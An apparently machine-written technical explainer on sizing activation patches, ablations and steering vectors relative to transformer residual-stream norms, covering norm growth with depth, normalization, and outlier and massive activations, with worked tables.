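# Sizing activation patches and perturbations against a transformer's own activation norms

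## Activations, interventions and the ways to measure their size

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, test what an activation does by changing it during a run and observing the output. They replace it with an activation from another text, delete part of it, or shift it in some direction. How much the output changes depends on both what they changed and how far they moved the activation, and these two effects are easy to confuse.

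### The residual stream

Most of this work describes the transformer as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, then passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. At any depth, the vector at a position is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models (768 in GPT-2 small) and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and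 the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would behave the same if the whole activation space were rotated, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Such a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so they are reasonable quantities to measure. However, the argument leaves out normalization, which matters a good deal here.

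### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

In most models each layer works on a normalized copy of the residual stream:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l))$$

where $F_l$ is the attention layer or the MLP. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes this "pre-norm" arrangement as the default in modern language models. The original normalizer, LayerNorm, comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. For a vector with $d$ coordinates,

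$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac1d\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}.$$

The model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$, and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}} = \gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

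According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. RMSNorm rescales every vector to norm $\sqrt d$ before applying the gain.

Both formulas give the same result for $x$ and for $10x$. If we add a displacement $\delta$ to $x$, dividing the numerator and denominator by $\lVert x\rVert$ shows that RMSNorm's output depends only on $x/\lVert x\rVert + \delta/\lVert x\rVert$. For fixed directions of $x$ and $\delta$, the change in the next layer's input therefore depends only on the length of $\delta$ relative to that of $x$. For example, a displacement of length 10 on an activation of length 20 has the same effect as a displacement of length 100 on an activation of length 200.

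Raw length still matters because the residual path bypasses the normalizer. If $x$ is doubled, the next layer computes the same output as before but adds it to a vector twice as long, so it changes that vector's direction less. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so in a pre-norm model, adding the same constant to every coordinate has no effect downstream, even though the perturbation has nonzero length. The same perturbation does have an effect under RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

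Some newer models, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, normalize each layer's output as well as its input. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* that this limits the stream to slower growth than plain pre-norm allows. Researchers can record the stream before or after the normalizer, so a reported norm is hard to interpret without knowing which they chose. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compared the two conventions for linear probes of sentence structure and found almost equal accuracy, except at the deepest layers, where the raw norms grow sharply.

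### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading account of what these vectors contain is that each feature, or property of the text that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space. The larger an activation's component along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested part of this account in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models and data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear classifiers did about as well on activations scaled to length one as on raw activations, while classifiers given only the length stayed near chance.

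Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. It can do so if the feature directions are nearly orthogonal and only a few features are active at once, though this causes some interference between them. The evidence for superposition in language models is still indirect, as *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) acknowledges, and comes mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders.

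A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. It learns to approximate each activation as closely as possible with a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, and an experimenter can add a multiple of it to an activation.

### Patching, ablating and adding

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations. The model then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the stored clean one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris",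 the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Experimenters usually repeat this over many layers, positions and components.

Denoising copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted run, and noising copies them from a corrupted run into a clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising shows which components are enough to restore a behaviour, while noising shows which ones the model needs to keep it. If a behaviour needs two components, for example, restoring only one of them in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks it.

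Ablation removes an activation by overwriting it. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Researchers disagree about which replacement is right. Activation steering adds a vector to the activation, $x' = x + \alpha\hat v$, where $\hat v$ has length one and $\alpha$ sets the strength. $\hat v$ is often computed by normalizing the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

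Each of these operations replaces the base activation $x$ with a new vector $x'$, giving a displacement $\delta = x' - x$. For a patch, $\delta$ is the source activation minus the base activation. For mean ablation, it is the dataset mean minus the base activation, and for zero ablation it is $-x$. The experimenter chooses the length of $\delta$ directly only when adding a vector. In the other cases the data determine the length, and papers often don't report it.

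Patching a single component, such as one attention head, changes the residual stream by the difference between the component's new and old outputs. This change can be small relative to the stream even when the patch replaces the head's entire output.

### Measuring the outcome

The broadest outcome measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

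Here $P$ is the output distribution from a reference run, $Q$ is the output distribution from the changed run, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it includes the effect of any change in the output, even one unrelated to the behaviour under study.

Logit difference is narrower. It is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, for instance "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalize it so that 0 means the corrupted run's performance and 1 the clean run's:

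$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has restored half of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most, because layers add to the residual stream and the logits are almost linear in those additions. Probabilities are not, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also suggest a partial recovery when there is none. In the corrupted run, "Rome" has a much higher logit than "Paris", so a patch that disrupts the computation and flattens the output will also lower "Rome" relative to "Paris". I expect this problem to be worst with large patches, so it helps to check the individual logits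 or the KL divergence as well.

The third measure is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, between the changed and unchanged residual streams at a later layer, before the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim typically change the activation at layer 2 and measure the distance at the second-to-last layer. In their data, the scale of this distance varied a lot from prompt to prompt, so raw values from different prompts are hard to compare.

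### Length, relative size and angle

The size of the intervention has three common measures. The absolute length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of the displacement $\delta$. The relative size $r = \lVert\delta\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$ is that length as a fraction of the base activation's length. The angle $\theta$ between $x$ and $x'$ satisfies $\cos\theta = x\cdot x' / (\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert)$.

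Which of them is the natural one depends on how the experimenter makes the change. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used two procedures, which they named "Straight" and "Sphere". Straight means adding a vector, and this in general changes both the direction and the length of the activation. Sphere means rotating the activation while its length stays constant:

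$$x' = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\,\lVert x\rVert\,\hat d_\perp$$

where $\hat d_\perp$ is the part of the chosen direction at right angles to $x$, scaled to length one.

The conversion between the relative size $r = \lVert \delta \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$ and the angle $\theta$ depends on whether the intervention adds a displacement or rotates the activation. If it adds a displacement $\delta$ orthogonal to $x$, then $x$ and $\delta$ are the two short sides of a right triangle, so the activation turns by $\theta = \arctan r$ and its norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. If it rotates $x$ by $\theta$ without changing its norm, the displacement has a component of length $\sin\theta\,\lVert x\rVert$ orthogonal to $x$ and one of length $(1-\cos\theta)\,\lVert x\rVert$ opposite to $x$, so by Pythagoras its length is $2\sin(\theta/2)\,\lVert x\rVert$.

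| Angle | Relative size needed when adding an orthogonal vector | Length after adding (base = 1) | Relative size when rotating at constant norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.18 | 1.02 | 0.17 |
| 20° | 0.36 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| 40° | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.68 |
| 60° | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 90° | out of reach | – | 1.41 |

For angles up to about 20 degrees, adding an orthogonal vector and rotating the activation require nearly the same displacement. At 40 degrees, roughly where Heimersheim and Mendel saw GPT-2 small's output start to respond to random perturbations, adding requires a displacement of 0.84 of the base length and rotating requires 0.68. Someone who takes 0.68 from a rotation experiment and adds an orthogonal vector of that length turns the activation by only 34 degrees.

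The arctan rule needs the right angle. An isotropic random direction nearly always satisfies it, since in $d$ dimensions its typical cosine with any given vector is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.04 in GPT-2 small. A difference between two real activations may not. If the displacement makes an angle $\varphi$ with $x$, the general formula is

$$\tan\theta = \frac{r\sin\varphi}{1 + r\cos\varphi}.$$

Displacements of equal length can turn the activation by different angles. With $r = 0.84$, a displacement at $\varphi = 120°$, which points partly against the activation, turns it by 51 degrees, while one at 60°, which points partly along it, turns it by only 27. Zero ablation is the extreme case. Its relative size is always 1, the same as that of a 60-degree rotation, but the resulting vector has no direction, so the angle is undefined.

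A full description of an intervention gives both the angle and the change in length, even though the model normalizes its activations. In their steering experiments, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations towards a concept by a set amount and then varied only the length. The strength of the concept in the output hardly changed, but length did affect perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better. At the strongest settings, perplexity was markedly lower with an activation 20 per cent longer than the original than with one at the original length, so the choice to keep the norm constant can affect the results.

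An effect reported without any of these sizes is close to uninterpretable. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 25 at an early layer, where activations have length 50, and the answer flips. The same vector does nothing at a late layer, where activations have length 500. The model may use the concept early and not late, but the difference may also come from the vector's relative size, which was 0.5 at the early layer and 0.05 at the late one. The early vector might have flipped the answer whatever its direction, and the late one might have been too small to test anything. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares steering methods across three models. Because a single fixed strength would have been negligible at one site and overwhelming at another, the paper sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's own norm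 and tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

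## How activation norms grow with depth and what this does to a perturbation of fixed size

In a pre-norm transformer, the norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer in 2023 measurements on dozens of prompts. The growth is approximately exponential from layer 5 to layer 41, where the logarithm of the norm rises in a nearly straight line with depth at most token positions. Averages usually exclude the first position, which behaves differently.

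A layer's output can be large even if it lengthens the residual stream by only 4.5 per cent. An output at right angles to the stream must be about 30 per cent as long as the stream to do this, and it turns the stream by 17 degrees. An output in the same direction as the stream needs to be only 4.5 per cent as long and doesn't turn it.

### Why the norm grows

The norm of the residual stream can grow exponentially with depth only if the layers' outputs grow along with it. Normalization gives each layer an input of standard size, and if the outputs were also roughly constant in size, the stream would grow by a smaller percentage at each layer. Exponential growth therefore means that either later layers have larger weights, or some property that survives normalization, such as the number of active features, increases with depth and makes the outputs larger.

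In GPT-2 XL the evidence favours larger weights. The matrices that determine what each attention head adds to the stream grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When MLPs receive random inputs of standard size, their outputs also grow by about 4.5 per cent per layer, at least in layers 30 to 43. The random inputs are an imperfect substitute for real ones, though, because they activated about four times as many MLP units and gave much larger outputs.

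Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found in *LayerRoPE* that the gain $\gamma$ applied after normalization changes systematically with depth in 16 pretrained models from nine families, most clearly before the MLPs. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99 per cent of the gain's coordinates follow the same rising curve.

The favoured explanation for why training gives GPT-2 XL weights that make the norm grow with depth, still a conjecture, is that LayerNorm makes old content easier to overshadow than to cancel. To cancel a vector $v$, a later layer has to add $-v$ at the right length. But LayerNorm divides the layer's input by the current norm, so the layer can't get the length right without some way of predicting that norm. Adding new content at a slightly larger scale requires no such prediction, and it shrinks the old content's share of the residual stream. Cancellation must still be possible, since the norm falls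 in the last layers of some EleutherAI models.

### Where growth is not exponential

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters that differed in where they normalize. In the pre-norm models, the variance of the activations rose linearly with depth at initialization and exponentially after training. It stayed roughly constant in "post-norm" models, which normalize the stream itself after each addition. With Peri-LN, the arrangement that also normalizes layer outputs (as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 do), the variance grew about linearly even after training:

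$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{l+1}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(x_l) + \beta_0$$

where $\beta_0$ is the roughly constant variance of a normalized output. The norm is then proportional to the square root of depth, so most of the relative growth happens early. Between layers 24 and 48 such a stream lengthens about 1.4-fold, against 2.9-fold at 4.5 per cent per layer. The relation assumes that successive outputs are nearly uncorrelated. If they all point the same way the norm can grow linearly, which is the upper limit that Kan and colleagues prove for Peri-LN.

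Norm growth varies a lot across released models. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the norm grows 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B, over the range of layers analysed in each. The per-layer factor for the Qwen model is 1.326, which can't hold throughout the network because over 36 layers it would multiply the norm by more than 20,000.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, layer updates are nearly orthogonal to the residual stream in the middle layers, then shrink relative to the stream and point increasingly along it in later layers. Measuring the norm at each layer is therefore better than estimating it from a single exponential curve.

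Some designers try to suppress the growth. Layer-Norm Scaling multiplies each layer's normalized input by $1/\sqrt{l+1}$, where $l$ is the layer's index. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports a simpler attempt that raised the starting norm from about 2 to about 45, which flattened the early part of the curve but worsened perplexity by 0.4. Srivastava and Kanan's design instead increases the growth by weakening what each layer receives and amplifying what it adds. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream's variance was 4 to 100 times that of the ordinary architecture. The design also reached the ordinary model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute, so a growing stream is not necessarily a defect. But where the variance is 100 times higher, a vector of fixed length is only a tenth as large relative to the stream as it would be in the ordinary model.

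*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaced the plain running sum with a learned weighted combination of earlier outputs and obtained more uniform output magnitudes across depth. The Kimi K3 model uses this method, with its 93 layers grouped into eight blocks (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). In such a model, the effect of changing one block's output on a later layer also depends on the weight that layer gives the block.

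### What normalization does to a small displacement

Take RMSNorm without its gain, $N(x) = \sqrt d\,x/\lVert x\rVert$, and write $\hat x$ for $x/\lVert x\rVert$. A small displacement $\delta$ changes the norm, to first order, only through its component along $x$:

$$\lVert x+\delta\rVert \approx \lVert x\rVert + \hat x\cdot\delta$$

Dividing $x+\delta$ by this and dropping second-order terms gives

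$$N(x+\delta) - N(x) \approx \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\bigl(\delta - (\hat x\cdot\delta)\,\hat x\bigr) = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\delta_\perp$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ at right angles to $x$. The normalizer divides the displacement by the activation's norm and removes its radial part, the part along $x$. The gain then multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean from both $x$ and $\delta$.

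For an orthogonal displacement of relative size 0.1, the formula is accurate to within 0.5%. At a relative size of 0.84, which rotates the activation by 40 degrees, the formula overstates the change in the normalized vector by about a fifth.

Normalization removes the radial part of a perturbation from the next layer's input, but that part stays in the residual stream, where it changes the relative effect of later layers' outputs. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes an architecture that stores the norm separately, so a layer's contribution does not depend on the norm.

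### A vector of length 10 in a growing stream

If the norm starts at 100 and grows by 4.5 per cent per layer, after 48 layers it is $100 \times 1.045^{48}$, or about 827. The table shows the effect of adding an orthogonal vector of length 10 at different depths.

| Layer | Norm of the stream | Relative size of a vector of length 10 | Angle it turns the activation | Length needed for a relative size of 10% |
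|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 5.7° | 10 |
| 12 | 170 | 5.9% | 3.4° | 17 |
| 24 | 288 | 3.5% | 2.0° | 29 |
| 36 | 488 | 2.0% | 1.2° | 49 |
| 48 | 827 | 1.2% | 0.7° | 83 |

The model's own early outputs also shrink relative to the residual stream as it grows. An MLP output of length 5 is 5 per cent of a stream of length 100, but only 1.3 per cent of the stream 30 layers later. Late layers might therefore work without the early outputs. The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ for which the model works essentially as before when each layer receives only the outputs of the last $k$ layers. In GPT-2 XL, the loss is nearly 9 at the shortest horizons and approaches its normal value of 3.14 as $k$ increases, falling most steeply between $k = 10$ and $k = 25$. GPT-2 small seems too small to have an effective layer horizon.

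That curve is confounded because a horizon of 25 changes nothing for the first 25 layers, which have no older outputs to lose, so the restriction affects only about half of the network. Dilution is also milder than "horizon" suggests. At 4.5 per cent growth per layer, the stream 25 layers earlier had a third of its current norm. If a layer can do without a component that large, norm growth alone doesn't explain why.

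### Layer sweeps with a single coefficient

A layer sweep applies the same intervention at each layer and plots the effect against depth. Researchers often take the peak as the place where the model uses the concept. But if the steering vector has length one and the coefficient is the same at every layer, the size of the perturbation relative to the activation norm falls along the sweep exactly as in the table.

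In a hypothetical model whose layers all respond identically and in proportion to relative size, the measured effect of a fixed-length vector still falls more than eightfold between the first layer and the last. If the layers instead respond only above a relative size of 3 per cent, a vector of length 10 works up to layer 27, one of length 5 only up to layer 11, and one of length 25 at every layer. Real models do have thresholds, though they vary with depth. Someone who ran only the sweep at length 10 might conclude that the model uses the concept in its first 27 layers. An easy check is to repeat the sweep with several coefficients, because a boundary that moves with the coefficient reflects size at least in part.

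A coefficient chosen for the last layer can also be too large for the first. A coefficient of 83 is a moderate 10 per cent of the activation norm at the last layer but 83 per cent at the first. Early layers would then look fragile, or unsuitable for steering, only because the vector was too long.

Norm growth affects layer sweeps less when they patch in activations from another run, because the displacement tends to grow with the activation norm. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that in three models, a typing error that changed a single token rotated the activation at that position by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The norm stayed almost the same, and the angle showed no systematic trend with depth. These rotations correspond to displacements of 0.73 to 0.94 times the activation norm, so their absolute length grows as the norm does. The difference between two mean activations should behave in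 much the same way if researchers use it at its original length. If they instead scale it to unit length at every layer and apply the same coefficient, the perturbation has a fixed size again and shrinks relative to the activations as their norm grows.

### What relative size corrects

The simplest remedy is to set the coefficient as a fraction of the norm, as Xenos and colleagues do, using either each activation's own norm or a typical value for the layer. This cancels the $1/\lVert x\rVert$ in the first-order formula, so early layers no longer have an advantage in a sweep just because their activations have smaller norms. It also makes models with different norms easier to compare.

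Scaling a perturbation to the local activation norm doesn't make the layers equivalent, because a late intervention has fewer layers after it to amplify the displacement, counteract it or use it to compute something new. At the last layer, only the final normalizer and the unembedding remain. However, an early displacement is diluted as the norm of the residual stream grows. If no layer responds to it, a displacement that is 10 per cent of the stream at layer 0 shrinks to 1.2 per cent at the output, while one added at the end is still 10 per cent. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the direction, so equal relative sizes at two depths don't guarantee an equal test.

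Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, provides some evidence on what later layers do to a displacement. At about an eighth of the depth, Guda rotated the part of the activation lying in a few directions along which prompts differ most, turning it by more than 100 degrees. In the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, that part was back within two degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. Guda calls this repair, but some of it may be dilution, since later layers keep adding to the same directions.

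A median over ordinary tokens, or each token's own norm, is a safer reference than a plain average, because the first token's norm can be far from typical. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports a 310-fold norm spike at the first token in Llama-3.1-8B. In seven models, Guda found that the standard deviation of the norm within a layer was only 2 to 4 per cent of its mean, which would make a single value per layer quite accurate. Those measurements cover only the final tokens of 40 similarly worded prompts, so the spread on ordinary text is probably larger.

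### Changing only the direction or only the norm

The first-order formula predicts that a displacement along the activation should do much less than an equally long one at right angles to it. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested this on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. For a chosen length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, they either scaled the activation by

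$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

or kept its norm and rotated it in a random direction by the angle that gives a displacement of the same length. Vardhan and Teja applied these changes at every token position in each of layers 8 to 15, where norms are typically 15 to 25, and measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. The unperturbed loss was 4.107. The relative sizes and angles below assume a norm of 20.

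| Length | Relative size | Angle of rotation | Loss increase from scaling | Loss increase from rotating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.9° | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 10% | 5.7° | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 25% | 14.4° | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 50% | 29.0° | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 100% | 60.0° | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Direction therefore matters far more than magnitude for small perturbations. The ratio falls partly because rotation can raise the loss only so far. An increase of 7.75 already brings the loss to nearly 12, which is worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The last row also doesn't isolate magnitude, because a length of 20 exceeds some of the activation norms, and shortening those activations by 20 reverses their direction.

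By the final layer, the rotations of length 5 had grown into a difference of 123.8 from the clean run, and the scalings into one of 38.9. Vardhan and Teja take this as a sign that the network amplifies directional errors more. Some of the growth is accumulation, because they perturbed eight consecutive layers, and eight displacements of length 5 in unrelated directions add up to about 14. At layer 15 the scaling runs differed from the clean run by 12.7, close to that figure, while the rotation runs differed by 35.9. Both differences roughly tripled over the remaining layers, so the ratio between them arose mostly while the perturbations were still being applied.

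In Pythia-1.4B, the ratio at length 2 was 56.8, compared with 23.2 in the smaller model. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction may matter more in larger models, but they used the same absolute lengths in both. If the larger model has longer activations, each length is a smaller relative change, and smaller relative changes give higher ratios anyway. Layer sweeps that use a fixed length have the same problem when activation norms differ between layers.

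OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, showed a ratio of 32.7 at length 2. But in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, scaling did about five times more damage than rotation at small lengths. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the normalizer causes this reversal. However, RMSNorm cancels a change of scale just as LayerNorm does, so the reversal must have some further cause.

The pattern reversed within Pythia-410M itself on subject-verb agreement. The unperturbed model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 89.5 per cent of pairs. At length 5, scaling lowered this to 69.1 per cent and rotation only to 87.9 per cent, even though rotation had nearly doubled the loss on ordinary text. Vardhan and Teja propose that the norm encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. But the correlation they found is 0.14, or about 2 per cent of the variance, which seems a weak explanation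 for a drop of 20 points. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the norm as irrelevant just because the next normalizer removes it.

Guda ran a similar comparison on ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The intervention preserved the direction of the predicted token and a few directions along which prompts vary most, and changed the remaining dimensions, over 99 per cent of the total. One version shuffled the coordinates of this remainder and flipped signs at random, which preserves its norm but destroys its direction. The other version halved the remainder's norm. At an early layer, the mean KL divergence was 2.846 after shuffling and 0.047 after halving. When the models generated text, 6.1 per cent of outputs were identical to the originals after shuffling, compared with 38.8 per cent after halving. Shuffling was more disruptive than halving in all ten models,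 and again when Guda intervened at about 70 per cent of the depth.

The 60-fold gap in KL divergence overstates the role of direction, because the two displacements differ in length. Shuffling with random signs gives a vector nearly orthogonal to the original, so the displacement is about 1.41 times the remainder's length, compared with 0.5 times for halving. If KL divergence grew with the square of the displacement, as it does for small changes, length alone would account for a factor of eight. Changes this large may not follow that rule, so the factor is only a rough guide. Some of the damage may also come from shuffling the few extreme coordinates into positions where extreme values don't normally occur.

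## How a few extreme coordinates and tokens distort the norm

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared coordinates, so one coordinate of 1,000 contributes as much to it as a million coordinates of 1. Transformers regularly produce values that large, in two patterns. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is far larger than the others at most tokens and on most inputs, so it inflates the norm of nearly every activation. A massive activation is an extreme value that appears in a few fixed coordinates and only at a few tokens, usually including the first. It can make the norm at those tokens a hundred times larger than at neighbouring ones.

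Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which carried massive activations. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, however, the two patterns share a coordinate. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that coordinate 1423 is unusually large at most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first token.

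### Outlier dimensions

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT and its relatives, which are post-norm models that predict masked words. In these models, the gain and bias of each layer's last normalizer set the scale of each output coordinate. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both parameters were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers, with looser thresholds for two of the models. They then set the gain and bias of those coordinates to zero in every layer, which removes the coordinates from the layers' outputs.

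In RoBERTa, deleting one outlier dimension (24 weights) raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23, and deleting both outlier dimensions raised it to 7.85. Deleting two random dimensions gave a loss of 2.00 on average. But the random dimensions hold much smaller values, so deleting them changes the activation much less. The comparison shows that the outliers matter, but not whether they matter because of what they contain or because of how large they are.

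Kovaleva and colleagues deleted both of BERT-base's outliers and measured the effect on a sentence-similarity task. The model's score fell by 44.1 points when they deleted the outliers after fine-tuning, but by 1.6 when they deleted them beforehand and the model could adapt during fine-tuning. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the sudden change in the inputs to later layers, not from the loss of irreplaceable information.

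Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few such dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens to find that coordinate's contribution to the average cosine. In GPT-2's final layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97 per cent of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for 99.6 per cent of the average cosine.

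These "rogue dimensions" also largely determined the cosine similarity between tokens' activations. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three from GPT-2's final layer, the cosines over the remaining 765 coordinates explained only 23 per cent of the variance in the original cosines. Like the norm, the angle between two activations can mostly reflect a handful of coordinates.

However, zeroing a rogue dimension in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. This need not contradict the BERT result, because the experiments differ. Kovaleva and colleagues deleted a dimension throughout the network, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel deleted it in one late layer at a time, by setting the normalizer's gain and bias to zero. In GPT-2, this removes the coordinate from the next matrix's input but leaves it in the denominator $\sigma$, where it still shrinks all the others.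 The experiment therefore tests the coordinate's direct contribution but not its effect on scale.

The large values line up with single coordinates, which is puzzling because rotating the whole space would leave the model's function unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, of which 20 to 60 in a typical layer exceeded 6 somewhere in a test batch. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features point in arbitrary directions, the coordinates of an activation should resemble draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

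The study then went through the possible causes:

- A normalizer that treats all coordinates alike left the tails at least as heavy, which rules out LayerNorm.
- Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so numerical precision is an unlikely cause.
- Models trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers did as well as the original. Their heavy tails appeared only in the layers' own coordinates, and almost vanished when every layer had a different rotation.

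The remaining possible cause was the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately and so gives coordinates a special status. The study attributes the effect to Adam only tentatively. *S2D* (2026) summarizes later evidence that supports this explanation. Models trained with Adam reach a kurtosis above 100, while models trained with plain gradient descent stay much lower.

Rotation spreads a large component over many coordinates without shortening it. For example, a component of length 1,000 in a random direction adds about 16 to each of 4,096 coordinates. So a model with no visible outlier dimensions can still have activations whose norm comes mostly from one direction.

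### Massive activations: zero versus mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. The two largest average 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. These activations appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

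To find out what these values do, Sun, Chen and colleagues set them either to zero or to their average over 100 text sequences, only in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table gives the perplexity on WikiText.

| Model | Source | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
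|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Sun, Chen and colleagues | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Sun, Chen and colleagues | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | Owen and colleagues | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | Owen and colleagues | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | Owen and colleagues | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Owen and colleagues | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | Owen and colleagues | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

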